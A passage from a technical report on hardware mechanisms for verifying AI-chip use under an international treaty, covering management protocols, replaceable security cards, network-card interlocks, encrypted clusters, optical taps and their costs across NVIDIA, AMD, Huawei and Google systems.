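This difference could affect whom a verifier has to trust. SPDM 1.2 includes commands that let an operator ask a device for a certificate request and then install a new certificate. Two states could use these commands to give each inspected device a certificate they had issued jointly. The device would also keep its vendor's certificate, which occupies the first slot on NVIDIA devices. The verifier would no longer depend on the vendor to confirm whether a certificate was valid, though the vendor might still have a copy of the device's key.

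Redfish versions also vary widely. For its DGX B300 server, NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* specifies version 1.7.0 of the protocol and the 2019.1 set of data definitions. By December 2025, DMTF (2025) was preparing to release the 2025.4 set. Inspectors' software would have to handle both old and new definitions.

Private extensions are harder to deal with. Blocker and colleagues accept that vendors will need them and define a common format for vendor-specific MCTP messages, with fields for the vendor's number, the message type and the length. The vendor decides what the rest of the message means. NVIDIA uses this format even for basic readings such as GPU temperature, for which PLDM has a standard message. In April 2025, an NVIDIA engineer added support for reading temperature this way to OpenBMC, an open-source software project for BMCs (Aghera, 2025, *History log of /openbmc/dbus-sensors/src/nvidia-gpu/OcpMctpVdm.cpp*).

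Google's public code site for BMC software has a copy of *nsmd*, the program that handles NVIDIA's messages, with a branch for Google's own changes. The code names values that an inspector could use, including power limits, clock speeds, the GPU's slot in the rack and the type of device at the other end of its NVLink connection. The last two could help show which GPUs work together. But Google's *Overview of nsmtool* refers readers to a specification on NVIDIA's SharePoint site for the meaning of the messages.

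AMD's *Alveo Card Out-of-Band Management Specification for Server BMC* describes PCIe cards that accept either AMD's own protocol or the standard PLDM over MCTP. Alveo is a separate product line from the Instinct GPUs used for training, so this is only indirect evidence about the MI325X. Huawei helped develop Redfish, and its servers' iBMC controllers support it with additional Huawei fields. Google co-wrote the OCP proposal but has published little about how its TPU boards implement the standards.

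Server makers can also present the same GPU board in different ways. In an example from Raineri and Ramachandran's *Aggregating the Redfish Model for Expansion Modules* (2025), one manufacturer lists the board as a separate system with its own processors and memory, while another merges the board's GPUs into the main server's list. A program that checks only one of these places would count zero GPUs on some servers. DMTF's published guidance recommends the merged form.

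### A common profile, still in draft

Cloud companies and chipmakers are trying to reduce these differences. According to DMTF's *GPU Profile Use Cases*, AMD, Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA have worked on a common Redfish profile for GPUs, which lists the data that every GPU server should provide. Huawei is not in that group.

In June 2026, the GPU profile was still a draft, version 0.9.1, according to the Open Compute Project's *Manageability Profile Workstream*. The profiles for servers and Ethernet network cards had reached version 1.0. OCP already has a program for testing conformance, the Redfish Interop Validator, which reads a profile, checks a product against it and produces a file that the supplier submits with the design. Inspectors could run the same program on servers from every vendor. It would show whether a server reports its power use in the right format, but not whether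 the figure is accurate.

The new draft of the interface specification, Leung's *GPU Accelerator Mgmt Interfaces Spec v1.1*, was further from finished. Reviewers questioned whether a GPU baseboard needs both Redfish and MCTP, and one warned that a rule for describing the board might conflict with existing Redfish practice. Another pointed out that the web address for requesting raw attestation data was invalid. These are ordinary problems in a draft, but if companies that want easier maintenance take years to agree on such details, two rival governments are unlikely to agree faster on a standard that a treaty depends on.

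### The replaceable management card

The BMC used to be fixed to a server's motherboard. The Data Center Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) moves the management and security parts onto a separate card (Cloudflare, *Introducing the Project Argus Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module design specification*, 2023). Cloudflare designed its version with Lenovo. Intel says it developed the DC-SCM standard with other hardware makers and cloud companies through OCP.

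Flex (2025) sells two DC-SCM cards, with a BMC chip, a separate root-of-trust chip and a security chip from the German company Infineon. A version built for verification could instead use chips that both states had inspected. Petrie and Aarne consider the DC-SCM a relatively simple place to put their guarantee processor, the auditable processor that checks whether an accelerator follows agreed rules. The accelerators' performance depends less on the DC-SCM than on the network card, and operators can replace the DC-SCM without changing the motherboard.

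The swap is simple but interrupts work. Lenovo's *Install the Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM)* tells technicians to power off the server and disconnect its power cords and external cables first. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs in GB200 trays, which hold four GPUs each, would need 25,000 cards. The cards would not all be identical. Petrie and Aarne call the NVL72 mostly compatible because it uses the standard electrical interfaces but its card is about 10% smaller. Flex sells separate models for versions 2.0 and 2.1 of the standard and says the server needs a matching connector.

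A replacement would also have to do everything the original card did. NVIDIA's *Endpoints Reference* documents the Redfish commands that its data-centre management software uses, including those to cut a server's power, install firmware and change the certificates for secure boot. The prover would be giving all these powers to a device that its rival helped to design, and a flaw in the card could stop a data centre. Leaving the existing card in place and giving the verifier read-only access to it would reduce the danger, but the readings would then come from the prover's own BMC.

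The card can read the board's power use and can collect temperatures, serial numbers, firmware versions and attestation reports through the other controllers. This data would help with an inventory and might show that a supposedly idle server is busy, but it would not show which model the server is training.

To learn more, the card would have to read the accelerator's memory, which holds the model's weights and intermediate results. Petrie and Aarne think this may be possible over PCIe, since NVIDIA lets other companies' devices read GPU memory directly, but they add that NVIDIA's current confidential-computing mode blocks such access. Speed is another limit. *Case Study* (Norton, 2025) presents a GB200 and GB300 tray in which the BMC is behind an older PCIe switch, on single-lane connections that can each carry about 1 gigabyte per second. Copying the 288 gigabytes of memory on one GB300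 GPU at that speed would take nearly five minutes, during which the GPU would overwrite much of it many times. The card could therefore check small samples of memory but could not follow a computation.

Its readings would also be fairly easy to falsify. Petrie and Aarne point out that the DC-SCM is not on the main data path, the route data takes to and from the accelerator during normal work. Someone who wants to understate a server's power use can add a small circuit to the sensor's wires that returns lower numbers, without affecting the training run. In an interlock, by contrast, all the accelerator's traffic passes through the verifier's device, so any false data the prover feeds the device also reaches the accelerators and corrupts the computation. The prover can still mislabel or disguise the workload.

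Memory reads over PCIe have the same weakness as the sensors, because they pass through several components and a sophisticated prover could tamper with one of them. Comparing the readings with independent ones, such as the power flowing into the whole rack, would make small falsifications harder to keep up. The DC-SCM is therefore a good place to collect information only if the verifier can check it elsewhere.

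### Standards bodies in the two countries

The Open Compute Project (OCP) began at Facebook in 2011. The same year, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent started Project Scorpio to design a common server rack, and the Open Data Center Committee (ODCC) later grew out of it. Both bodies serve large buyers who want several suppliers to make interchangeable equipment, and neither set out to help governments inspect each other.

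In 2024, NVIDIA contributed the designs of the GB200 NVL72's rack and liquid-cooled trays to OCP, and it plans to do the same with the Vera Rubin rack and innovations from its compute tray. Engineers from any country can use these designs to work out where a module would fit. The designs cover mechanical and electrical parts but not the NVLink protocol. NVIDIA's NVLink Fusion programme, which Norton describes as open, allows other companies' accelerators into the rack, but those companies need a licence from NVIDIA.

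OCP is also working on alternatives. Its April 2026 announcement, AAP's *Delivering an Open Data Center Ecosystem for AI*, includes requirements for using Ethernet as a scale-up network and a wider open rack, which AMD uses for Helios. AMD, Google, Meta and Microsoft back UALink, a separate open standard for scale-up links, and Alibaba joined its board in January 2025.

In 2024, Tencent and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, launched ETH-X, an ODCC project to build large scale-up systems on Ethernet. Huawei instead has its own scale-up link, Unified Bus, and published version 2.0 of the specification in September 2025. The CloudMatrix 384 uses an earlier version, so the specification may not be a reliable guide to machines already in service. For newer machines, American engineers could have more documentation on Unified Bus than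 Chinese engineers have on NVLink.

If Ethernet replaces the private links, a verifier could reuse much more of its equipment across vendors. The change would still take years to reach most machines, and the companies could put data in their own formats inside standard Ethernet frames. The two countries' management standards have diverged less than their scale-up links, since Alibaba and Huawei both belong to the group of companies behind Redfish. The two sides would probably agree on a common module more easily if OCP and ODCC published the same specification, because each side's operators already buy equipment built to their own body's standards.

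### What an adapter can absorb

A good adapter can handle many differences between models without the vendor's permission, though it takes patient engineering and a test on each model. For example, NVIDIA's *Endpoints Reference* documents different Redfish locations for the event logs of servers from Dell, HPE and Lenovo, and three different locations for changing start-up settings. NVIDIA's software also accepts two spellings of the field for a network address and removes stray spaces from serial numbers. Other differences of this kind include Raineri and Ramachandran's two ways of listing a GPU board, different versions of a published standard, and card sizes and connectors with public dimensions.

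The vendor's documents are necessary when a module has to interpret private data. NVIDIA's *Collateral References* lists many of the company's management and telemetry specifications by their number in NVOnline, its portal for business partners, with no public link. An engineer can learn some of the message formats from the open code, but would have to guess whether a counter includes all the chip's work and what resets it. Google would have to explain the management interfaces of its TPU boards, and Huawei would have to explain its additional iBMC fields and the version of Unified Bus in the CloudMatrix 384. An agreement could require each vendor to give these documents to both states' technical teams. The teams would then have to test whether the hardware behaves as the documents describe, because a vendor under government pressure could leave something out.

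Other differences would remain even if every vendor published everything. NVLink's copper and Huawei's fibre need different receivers, and a device made for OAM boards needs a different connector to fit SXM. Fully liquid-cooled trays need a module with its own cold plate. Ascend chips with built-in network ports need a device on the cable or the switch, because they have no separate network card to replace. Accelerators too old to sign SPDM measurements would have to be identified externally or retired. For all these cases, engineers could use the same module processor, software and evidence format and build different hardware around them. Each version would need its own security review, since a prover could attack the connector or the cooling plate as well as the processor.

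## A common module on the network card or PCIe slot

The most detailed plan for a module that could serve every vendor's chips is flexHEG, in which a guarantee processor monitors what an accelerator does. Chipmakers could build this processor into new accelerators, but Petrie and Aarne also look at ways for other engineers to add it to existing ones. They consider the network card the most promising place for it, because operators can replace the card and it carries data between accelerators in different racks.

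### How an interlock works

The guarantee processor gets its best evidence from an interlock, which carries all of the accelerator's traffic. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) gives an early example, an interlock that executable instructions have to pass through.

Suppose one accelerator sends intermediate results to another in a different rack. The data leave the chip and enter a buffer, a small memory on the interlock. The guarantee processor reads some or all of the buffer and checks whether a rule is met, for example that the receiving accelerator belongs to the declared cluster. It signs the result, and the data go to the second accelerator, where another interlock can run its own checks. If a check fails, the interlock can hold the data back, though an agreement might require only a record of the failure.

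In the simplest version, ordinary network hardware moves the data and the guarantee processor only reads the buffer. The processor can then be fairly small and slow, which makes it easier for two states that distrust each other to inspect.

The interlock treats the accelerator as a black box, so its designers need to know little about how an H200 or an Ascend works inside. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) say the module's processor would ideally read four things: the accelerator's instructions, its incoming and outgoing data, snapshots of its memory, and usage figures. If the accelerator's design is secret, the processor may be able to rely only on the data that pass through it and on its own clock. They also argue that outsiders can audit a separate chip more easily than a block inside a closed accelerator. The vendor could design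 each accelerator not to run without this chip, to stop anyone from diverting accelerators before the chip is installed, but the module would then depend on the vendor again.

Traffic shows which accelerators work together and what they exchange, but not everything they compute. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that developers declare each operation, such as a matrix multiplication on particular blocks of data, and that the guarantee processor recompute a random sample. They suggest making this processor about as powerful as one of the 192 small computing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU, or roughly 0.5% of the whole chip. It would need the inputs and outputs of the sampled operations, but many of these never leave the accelerator's memory.

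Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that each accelerator would produce 10 kilobytes of declarations per second. A job on 100,000 accelerators would therefore produce a gigabyte every second, so the modules would have to share the work of checking the declarations. Petrie and Aarne think this kind of logging needs significant research before anyone can deploy it.

An operator could bypass an interlock by running a cable around it, so flexHEG also includes a secure enclosure. For verification, the enclosure only needs to show that someone has opened it, but for enforcement it would have to disable the accelerator before an intruder could bypass the rules. An enclosure could surround a chip, a rack or a building. Larger ones are quicker to design but harder to keep closed, since hardware fails often. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,000 H100s, had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and Meta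 attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware problems. Inspectors would need a routine for repairs, because otherwise every failed part would give the operator a reason to open the enclosure.

The interlock is still a proposal. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues described work on a proof of concept built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit. The flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mentioned in 2025 measures power use and does not test the interlock.

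### A new network card or a spare slot

The two main ways to attach a module to a server without changing the accelerator are to replace the network card with it or plug it into a spare PCIe slot. Each tray of an NVL72 rack has eight slots for PCIe drives, and Petrie and Aarne note that operators may not use them all.

| | Replacement network card | Device in a spare PCIe slot |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | All traffic through that card | None, unless the server sends it a copy |
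| Accelerator memory | Readable if the accelerator's driver allows it | Readable if the accelerator's driver allows it |
| Needed from the vendor | Access to memory, and compatibility with the cluster's network software | Access to memory |
| Power to block work | Can stop jobs that use the scale-out network | Very little |
| Easiest deception | Disguise the workload, or send data by another route | Falsify the memory readings |
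| If the module fails | The accelerator may lose its network connection | The accelerator keeps working |

Both would read the accelerator's memory by direct memory access (DMA), in which one device reads another's memory without copying the data through the CPU. This depends on software that the prover controls. *The DMA Streaming Framework* (2026) describes the standard Linux mechanism, dma-buf, in which one driver offers a region of memory and another accepts it. The framework itself accesses GPU memory using NVIDIA functions that hold a region in place until the driver signals that the access must end. A dishonest prover could alter the driver to offer the verifier a region of harmless data while the real work continues elsewhere.

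The network card often reads outgoing data directly from the accelerator's memory. These readings are as hard to falsify as an interlock's, because the same data go on to the next accelerator. The card's readings of other parts of memory lack this protection, as do all readings by the device in the spare slot.

A module on the network card or in a PCIe slot, like the management card, could only sample the AI chip's memory. An H100 moves about 3 terabytes per second to and from its memory, about 120 times what a 200-gigabit-per-second link carries in each direction.

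Cloud companies already use network cards to enforce rules on their servers. *SADRA* (2026) gives Amazon's Nitro and NVIDIA's BlueField as examples and explains that the network card is a good place for enforcement because it checks every remote request and software on the server cannot alter the checks. Petrie and Aarne report that Amazon fits its own network cards in its NVL72 systems, which shows that NVIDIA's racks can work with another company's card. But Amazon owns both the Nitro cards and the building, and the cards protect it against customers' software. A treaty module would have to withstand the owner of the building, who can take the server apart.

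Replacing the network card would also disrupt the data centre more than using the spare PCIe slot. Large cloud companies configure clusters in their own ways and use their own hardware to encrypt traffic, and Petrie and Aarne expect that replacing these would be possible but costly. The spare slot would suit an early trial, since a fault there is unlikely to stop a training run, but the network card is the better place for evidence that must convince a rival state.

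### Forming an encrypted cluster

A single module can report only on the data that pass through it. To establish which accelerators work together, the modules must recognise one another and prevent anyone from changing the data on the way. Petrie and Aarne propose that they form an encrypted cluster in seven steps:

1. The operator declares which devices may send data to which others, and gives the unique identity of each.
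2. Each guarantee processor works out from this declaration where it will need to send data.
3. It obtains the recipients' public keys. In one version, it asks an outside authority, which returns the keys with a certificate of approval and perhaps a limit on time or bandwidth. In the other, it finds the keys in a table stored on the device.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the encryption hardware on its outgoing path.
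5. It encrypts the session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and, if the rules require it, check that the sender has approval.
7. They load the session key into the hardware on their incoming paths, and the job can begin.

Public-key encryption is slow, so the modules use it only to exchange session keys. They then encrypt the data with AES-GCM, which is faster and also reveals any change to the data. The accelerators do not need to take part, so an H200 and an MI325X could use identical modules.

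If the third step relies on an outside authority, that authority could keep a record of every cluster, which would help a verifier, but it could also stop a rival's work by refusing permission. The stored table avoids this problem, but somebody has to compile it. Manufacturers usually provide such tables. For an international agreement, however, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the modules' manufacture publish its own, so that others can compare them.

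Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, which suits AI workloads because accelerators often send the same data to many others. However, a compromised module at any recipient could read everything the sender transmits with that key and forge messages from it. To limit forgery, each sender could occasionally sign a hash of its earlier traffic with its private key. Some network switches add up results from several accelerators in transit, which they can't do with encrypted data. These switches would need their own guarantee processors and session keys, so the verifier would have to inspect the switches too.

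### What encryption would cost

Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encryption by comparing it with the computing power of an H100, which can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple 8-bit operations per second. AES-256 applies 14 rounds of about four operations to each byte, which they round to 50 operations. The authentication that reveals changes adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. The share of the chip's computing power is therefore:

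share = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

| Traffic | Bandwidth | Operations per second | Share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 6.75 × 10¹³ | 3.4% |
| Accelerator memory | 3,000 GB/s | 2.25 × 10¹⁴ | 11.4% |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 9.6 × 10¹² | 0.48% |

Petrie and Aarne's formula for PCIe repeats the memory bandwidth of 3,000 GB/s, which would give 11%. Their stated answer of about 0.5% is correct for the PCIe bandwidth of 128 GB/s, which they give elsewhere.

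These percentages indicate how much circuitry encryption needs. An H100 wouldn't run 3% slower, because dedicated circuits would do the encryption, as they already do for its PCIe traffic. The delay can also be short, because the hardware can do most of the AES calculation before the data arrive.

The same formula applies to network cards. A 400-gigabit card carries up to 100 gigabytes per second when both directions are busy, and encrypting that would take about 0.4% of an H100's computing power. Encrypting the 1,600 gigabits per second that each GPU has in a Vera Rubin rack would take about 1.5%. Modern network cards can already encrypt traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second, so encryption is unlikely to rule out a module on the scale-out network. Encrypting everything between the accelerator and its memory would be a much larger job and would require changes to the accelerator itself.

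If a module is too slow to authenticate all the data, it could authenticate only some blocks. A secret seed shared by the sender and recipient would determine which blocks carry real signatures and which carry fake ones. If recipients check one block in 100 at random, someone who alters 300 blocks has about a 5% chance of escaping detection. But this method leaves the data readable to anyone on the network, and a single altered block would usually go undetected.

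### SCENIC and the missing Ascend test

*SCENIC* (Ramhorst, Heer and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source network card that can read and write the memory of both NVIDIA and AMD GPUs. It is the closest thing to a working neutral card, though it was not designed for treaty verification. The card uses field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. It has room for up to 16 separate processing units that work on data as it passes, and one of these could run a guarantee processor's checks.

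The fastest version runs at 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) per second. Transfers to and from AMD GPUs used the link's full capacity. Transfers with NVIDIA GPUs were slower, especially when the card read from GPU memory, the direction a verifier needs most. Ramhorst and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the test machine, where even transfers between the card and the CPU reached only 20 gigabytes per second instead of the expected 23 to 25. They have not yet explained why reads slowed more.

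A faster card would have less time to check each packet. At 200 gigabits per second, a full-sized packet arrives every 167 nanoseconds, which gives SCENIC's circuits about 65 clock cycles. At 800 gigabits per second, they would have about 16. Ramhorst and colleagues say this rules out ordinary embedded processors for work on every packet. A treaty module would therefore need fixed circuits to hash or encrypt all the traffic, while its guarantee processor examined samples. Ramhorst and colleagues plan a 400-gigabit version, which would equal the scale-out bandwidth of one GPU in a GB200 rack but only a quarter of a Vera Rubin GPU's.

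SCENIC also shows how hard neutrality is in hardware. Its design is public, but AMD supplies the FPGAs and the circuits that handle Ethernet and PCIe. AMD also donated the test cluster and paid for part of the work. A Chinese inspector could study SCENIC's code and still worry about the chip that runs it. Petrie and Aarne still see advantages in FPGAs, because their regular structure may be easier to inspect and because engineers can arrange the same logic in different ways, which makes it harder to plant a hidden circuit that works.

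Ramhorst and colleagues report no test with Huawei's Ascend chips, and there seems to be no public equivalent for them. In the nearest result, *HAWK* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sent data directly from the memory of NVIDIA A100 GPUs to that of Tenstorrent p150a accelerators, which are not GPUs. For a transfer of 2,560 megabytes, the delay was within 0.39% of the delay between two GPUs, and the direct route was about 25 times as fast as copying through the host computers.

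The experiment also showed that the two chips arrange the same table of numbers differently and spread it differently across their memory, so Park and colleagues had to rearrange the data for the Tenstorrent chip. Even with a perfect copy of an Ascend's memory, an inspector would need to know Huawei's layout to interpret it.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has no scale-out network card to replace, because the Ascend chips have their own network ports. Its servers do contain a card called Qingtian, but according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), it connects the CPUs to storage, management systems and the outside world. A verifier who replaced it would learn little about how the Ascend chips work together.

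The module for these machines would have to be a relay on the cable. Since Huawei's scale-out network uses a standard form of Ethernet, the relay could use the same packet-processing circuits as a card in an NVIDIA or AMD server. It would have no PCIe connection for reading the NPU's memory, but it might be able to read that memory over the network if Huawei's software allowed it. Huawei hopes to merge the scale-out network with the one that Qingtian serves, so a relay designed for today's machines might not suit later ones.

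### Work that stays inside one scale-up network

A module on the scale-out network has no access to traffic on the scale-up network, which can connect 72 GPUs in an NVL72 rack, 384 NPUs in a CloudMatrix 384, or thousands of Google's TPUs.

A relay would miss most of the calculation in Huawei's system for running the DeepSeek-R1 model. The model consists partly of many specialised sub-networks, called experts, which Huawei can spread over 320 dies on 160 Ascend chips. The experts constantly exchange data over the Unified Bus, where the relay would not record it. The relay would record transfers on the scale-out network, which carries stored results from the NPUs that process a prompt to those that generate the answer.

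Some large jobs could fit inside one such system. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of NVIDIA's H800 GPUs in 56 days, according to Petrie and Aarne. At the same speed per chip, 384 chips would need about 300 days, and 72 chips would need more than four years. Newer GPUs are faster than the H800, so a modern rack would need less time. Fine-tuning a model usually takes far less computing than training it, so a state could fine-tune one in a single rack without using the scale-out network.

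Data can enter and leave an NVL72 rack without passing through its scale-out cards, because the rack also connects to one network for storage and the internet and to another for management. If a verifier covers only the scale-out cards, these routes stay open and the cards are not a true interlock. One solution is to enclose the whole rack, treat it as a black box, and put a module on every connection that leaves it. The verifier would know what entered and what came out, but would need other evidence, such as power use, to judge how much work the rack did in between.

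The alternative is to monitor the scale-up network directly. All NVLink traffic between the GPUs in an NVL72 passes through switches in the rack, and Petrie and Aarne mention switches as another place for a guarantee processor. But those 72 GPUs can together send about 65 terabytes per second, as much as 2,600 SCENIC cards could carry. NVIDIA would also have to open up its switches, and Huawei would have to do the same for the Unified Bus.

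### A minimum interface specification

No published standard specifies what a treaty module must do on every vendor's hardware. The table below draws on the flexHEG reports, SCENIC and the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose for the edge of a data centre, and adds requirements that follow from the weaknesses described above.

| Item | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Identity | The module generates its own private key, which never leaves it. Both states certify the public key and record which accelerators the module serves. |
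| Data access | The module receives all data that enter and leave through its connection. The states list every other connection and cover or seal it. Memory access is an optional extra. |
| Timing | The module has its own protected clock and numbers its records in order, so that a missing record is obvious. |
| Signed output | Each record contains hashes of the traffic, the amount of data, the result of each check and the software version. Records have a fixed length and leave at fixed intervals. |
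| Updates | The module accepts new software or circuits only with signatures from an agreed number of parties, and never returns to an older version. |
| Failure | The module reports every interruption. Neighbouring modules stop exchanging data with it after an agreed time. |

Memory access is optional because the minimum requirements have to apply to every vendor, and researchers have demonstrated it on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs but not on Huawei's Ascend chips. If a treaty required it now, American inspectors would learn less about Huawei's chips than Chinese inspectors would about NVIDIA's. The two states could add the requirement once all the vendors had documented their memory layouts and an independent team had tested the readings.

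To meet the identity requirement, engineers could build on *TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a network card with a very small root of trust and uses formal verification to check the design mathematically. One coauthor works at Huawei's research laboratory in Edinburgh. The proof covers the design but not the finished card.

The fixed length and timing of the records protect the prover, because a malicious module could otherwise leak part of a model's weights by sending some records slightly early or hiding data in an unused field. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway retimes its hashes before they reach the verifier and gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. Both sides can also record when each hash arrives, so neither must rely entirely on the other's clock. A treaty module could use the same arrangement.

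Updates are a particular risk with FPGAs, because new circuits can change what the module does. SCENIC replaces one of its network-control circuits in about 8 milliseconds. The rule on signatures must therefore cover circuits as well as software. Requiring two of three signatures would keep either state from blocking a repair alone, but it would make the choice of the third party critical. Petrie and colleagues point out that a module used only for verification doesn't need compulsory updates, because its signed records show which version it is running. A verifier can refuse records from a version with a known flaw.

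The hardest rule to settle is what a module should do when it fails. If a broken module blocks all traffic, a rival who finds a flaw in the design could shut down a data centre. If it lets traffic through unchecked, the operator has a reason to break it. In a data centre with 100,000 modules that each work 99.9% of the time, about 100 will be out of order at any time. These would matter little if scattered at random, but an operator could arrange for 100 failures in the same cluster and use it unobserved. The encrypted cluster allows a compromise. A broken module could let its current job continue for a short, agreed period, after which neighbouring modules would not issue it a new session key. The accelerator behind it could still run but could not join a large job over the scale-out network until inspectors had seen the module.

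## Network taps and power meters outside the server

A passive network tap on the cable outside the server copies traffic without interrupting it, even if the verifier's equipment breaks. A power meter on the supply line is equally safe for the accelerator, whereas a broken module on the network card can cut it off from the network. The tap and meter can't stop forbidden work or read an accelerator's memory, but a verifier can add both to existing data centres without opening the servers. They also depend less on who made the chip, although cables, encryption and power use still vary between vendors.

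### Splitting the light

Data centre links longer than a few metres are mostly glass fibres that carry data as pulses of light. A passive optical splitter is made of fibres fused together so that a fixed share of the light crosses from one to the other. It has no power supply and no software. In a 90/10 splitter, nine tenths of the light continues to its destination and one tenth goes to the verifier. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, keeps the verifier from sending anything back.

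The receiver must still be able to read the signal after the splitter has diverted part of the light. The loss in decibels is −10 log₁₀ of the share of light that continues, which gives 0.46 dB for a 90/10 splitter and 0.22 dB for a 95/5 one. Imperfections and joints add up to about 0.3 dB. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, April 2026) calculates which links can tolerate that loss. Single-mode fibre, which has a very narrow core and usually connects separate groups of servers, generally can. The cheaper multimode fibre in many NVIDIA clusters generally can't, unless the operator removes some of the connectors. The paper also cites measurements from Meta's data centres, where some links already receive very weak signals. Another half a decibel of loss across such a fleet would make more links fail.

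The verifier gets only 10% of the light. A good receiver can barely read that beam at the speeds of today's 400-gigabit links, and the faster lanes of upcoming 1.6-terabit links will probably need an amplifier.

Google's TPU pods are especially hard to tap. Their fibres carry data in both directions at the same wavelength, and the components that separate the two directions lose light, as do Google's optical switches. This leaves little light for a tap. The choice of vendor can therefore affect verification even when the verifier works only with the optical fibres.

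### From light to a record

The tap's receiver turns the light back into bits. A small processor then finds where each packet begins and ends, hashes its contents and adds the time. It signs the result and sends it to the verifier, while the prover keeps the contents.

Weeks later, the verifier can pick a hash and demand the matching data. The prover loads the data into a secure cluster, which hashes it again. If the two hashes agree, the cluster checks the data against the declared work, usually by recomputation. The prover can put its own splitter on the tap's output and then recompute every hash, as in the gateway Cankaya and colleagues propose.

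The parties have to agree on exactly what to hash. Every packet carries headers with addresses and sequence numbers, which network software normally discards on delivery. If the tap hashes the headers too, an honest prover who did not store them cannot reproduce the hash. Cankaya suggests hashing only the contents, since storing the headers would roughly triple the storage needed.

The hashing must also keep up with the link. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports a hardware engineering firm's tests on a 400-gigabit link, which can carry up to 595 million packets per second. At that rate, 64-bit hashes would produce an accidental match after about nine seconds on average, and 128-bit hashes after more than a thousand years. A server with a 32-core processor kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more using two fast algorithms, AES-GMAC and SipHash. The encryption hardware on NVIDIA's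 BlueField-3 network processor reached only 162 gigabits per second. One large server per link is hardly practical for a data centre with 10,000 links, so Amodo expects some verification plans to need FPGAs or custom chips, neither of which it has built yet.

Both fast algorithms rely on a secret key, which is a problem for a treaty. A prover who learnt the key might be able to construct innocent data that gave the recorded result, but without it the prover can't recompute the hashes to check what the tap is sending. An ordinary cryptographic hash avoids this conflict because it needs no key, but BLAKE3, the only one Amodo timed, kept up only with very large packets of 9,000 bytes. Cankaya calculates that another, SHA-3, could handle 410 gigabits per second using about 13% of an FPGA that costs some $4,000. If so, Amodo's bottleneck is the ordinary processor, not the hash.

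Financial exchanges already record traffic at high speed. The German stock exchange has disclosed that it uses dozens of FPGA devices to capture and timestamp trading firms' traffic. But the exchange controls the site where it records, while under a treaty the site would belong to the party being inspected.

### The edge, the storage links and the links between accelerators

A verifier can place taps at several levels of the network. Cankaya's cost estimates cover only parts and leave out the guards, seals and cameras that would stop an operator from running a cable around the tap.

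| Links tapped | What the tap captures | Coverage | Share of data-centre cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre edge (north-south) | Prompts, commands and outputs | All traffic | Under 0.01% | Work that stays inside the building |
| Storage (east-west) | Datasets, models loaded, saved copies of a model in training | All traffic, as hashes | 0.3% to 0.5% | Undeclared use of a declared model |
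| Between large groups of accelerators (east-west) | Intermediate results that the groups exchange | Random samples | About 0.2% | Jobs that fit in one group |
| Between servers within a group (east-west) | The same, for smaller jobs | Random samples | Up to 1.5% | Jobs that fit in one server or copper-linked rack |

Tapping the network edge is cheap because AI systems produce little text for their size. Cankaya starts with a unit of 256 NVIDIA Hopper GPUs that generates 385,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. Each token takes up about 250 bytes once the software that sends it to a customer has added formatting. The unit therefore sends out 0.77 gigabits per second, and a data centre with 200,000 GPUs sends about 600. Cankaya multiplies this by 100 to allow for other traffic, and estimates that the taps would need about 300 transceivers at $450 each and 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each,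 for a total of $885,000. Colossus 1, an xAI data centre of that size, cost about $9.3 billion, so the taps would add 0.0095%.

Cankaya had no figures for the traffic of a real AI data centre, and the factor of 100 is a guess. Traffic ten times heavier than this guess would raise the share to only about 0.1%, so an error would hardly matter for the cost. It would matter more for security, because an operator might try to hide instructions and results inside permitted traffic, and there is more room to hide them when more of the traffic can't be checked by recomputation. The gateway would resend the traffic in a cleaned-up form to reduce that room, but nobody has measured how much would remain at a working site.

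Taps on storage links would show which datasets a job reads and which model it loads. Storage traffic comes in bursts, averaging about 3 gigabytes per second but peaking at about 40 in a storage system that DeepSeek has documented. Several units could therefore share one bank of hashing processors if they avoided peaking together. Cankaya's parts list comes to between $35,000 and $60,000 for a 256-GPU unit that costs $12 million. If the existing fibre is unsuitable, new transceivers would add about $40,000, bringing the total to between 0.6% and 0.8% of the unit's cost. These taps would catch an operator who loads an undeclared model, but not one who secretly gives extra work to a declared model that is already in memory.

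The links between accelerators carry far too much data to record in full. The same unit can exchange about 205 terabits per second with other units, counting both directions. Cankaya therefore proposes putting a splitter on each of the unit's 256 fibres and using an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen fibre at a time to a recorder. The switch would cost $10,000 to $15,000 and the FPGA $5,000. With smaller parts, the total is about $25,000, or 0.2% of the unit's price. Tapping the links inside the unit costs more, largely because many use multimode fibre and the operator would have to replace the transceivers.

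The recorder would keep only about 0.01% of the traffic, but the prover could not know which part. If the switch moved to a new fibre every second and a secret training job kept three of the 256 fibres busy for an hour, the verifier would record part of that job about 42 times. Each recording would be a block of numbers with no obvious meaning, so operators would have to label every transfer with its job, training step and position in the model. The verifier could then check the block against the declared work. A false or missing label would itself be suspicious.

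Production is a bigger obstacle than price. With one optical switch for every 256 GPUs, covering the equivalent of 15 million H100s would take about 58,600 switches, and covering the 100 million projected for 2027 would take about 390,000. Manufacturers made roughly 10,000 switches in 2023, and one forecast for 2029 is just over 50,000. Cankaya expects a treaty to cover the network edge first, storage links within about a year, and accelerator links over several years.

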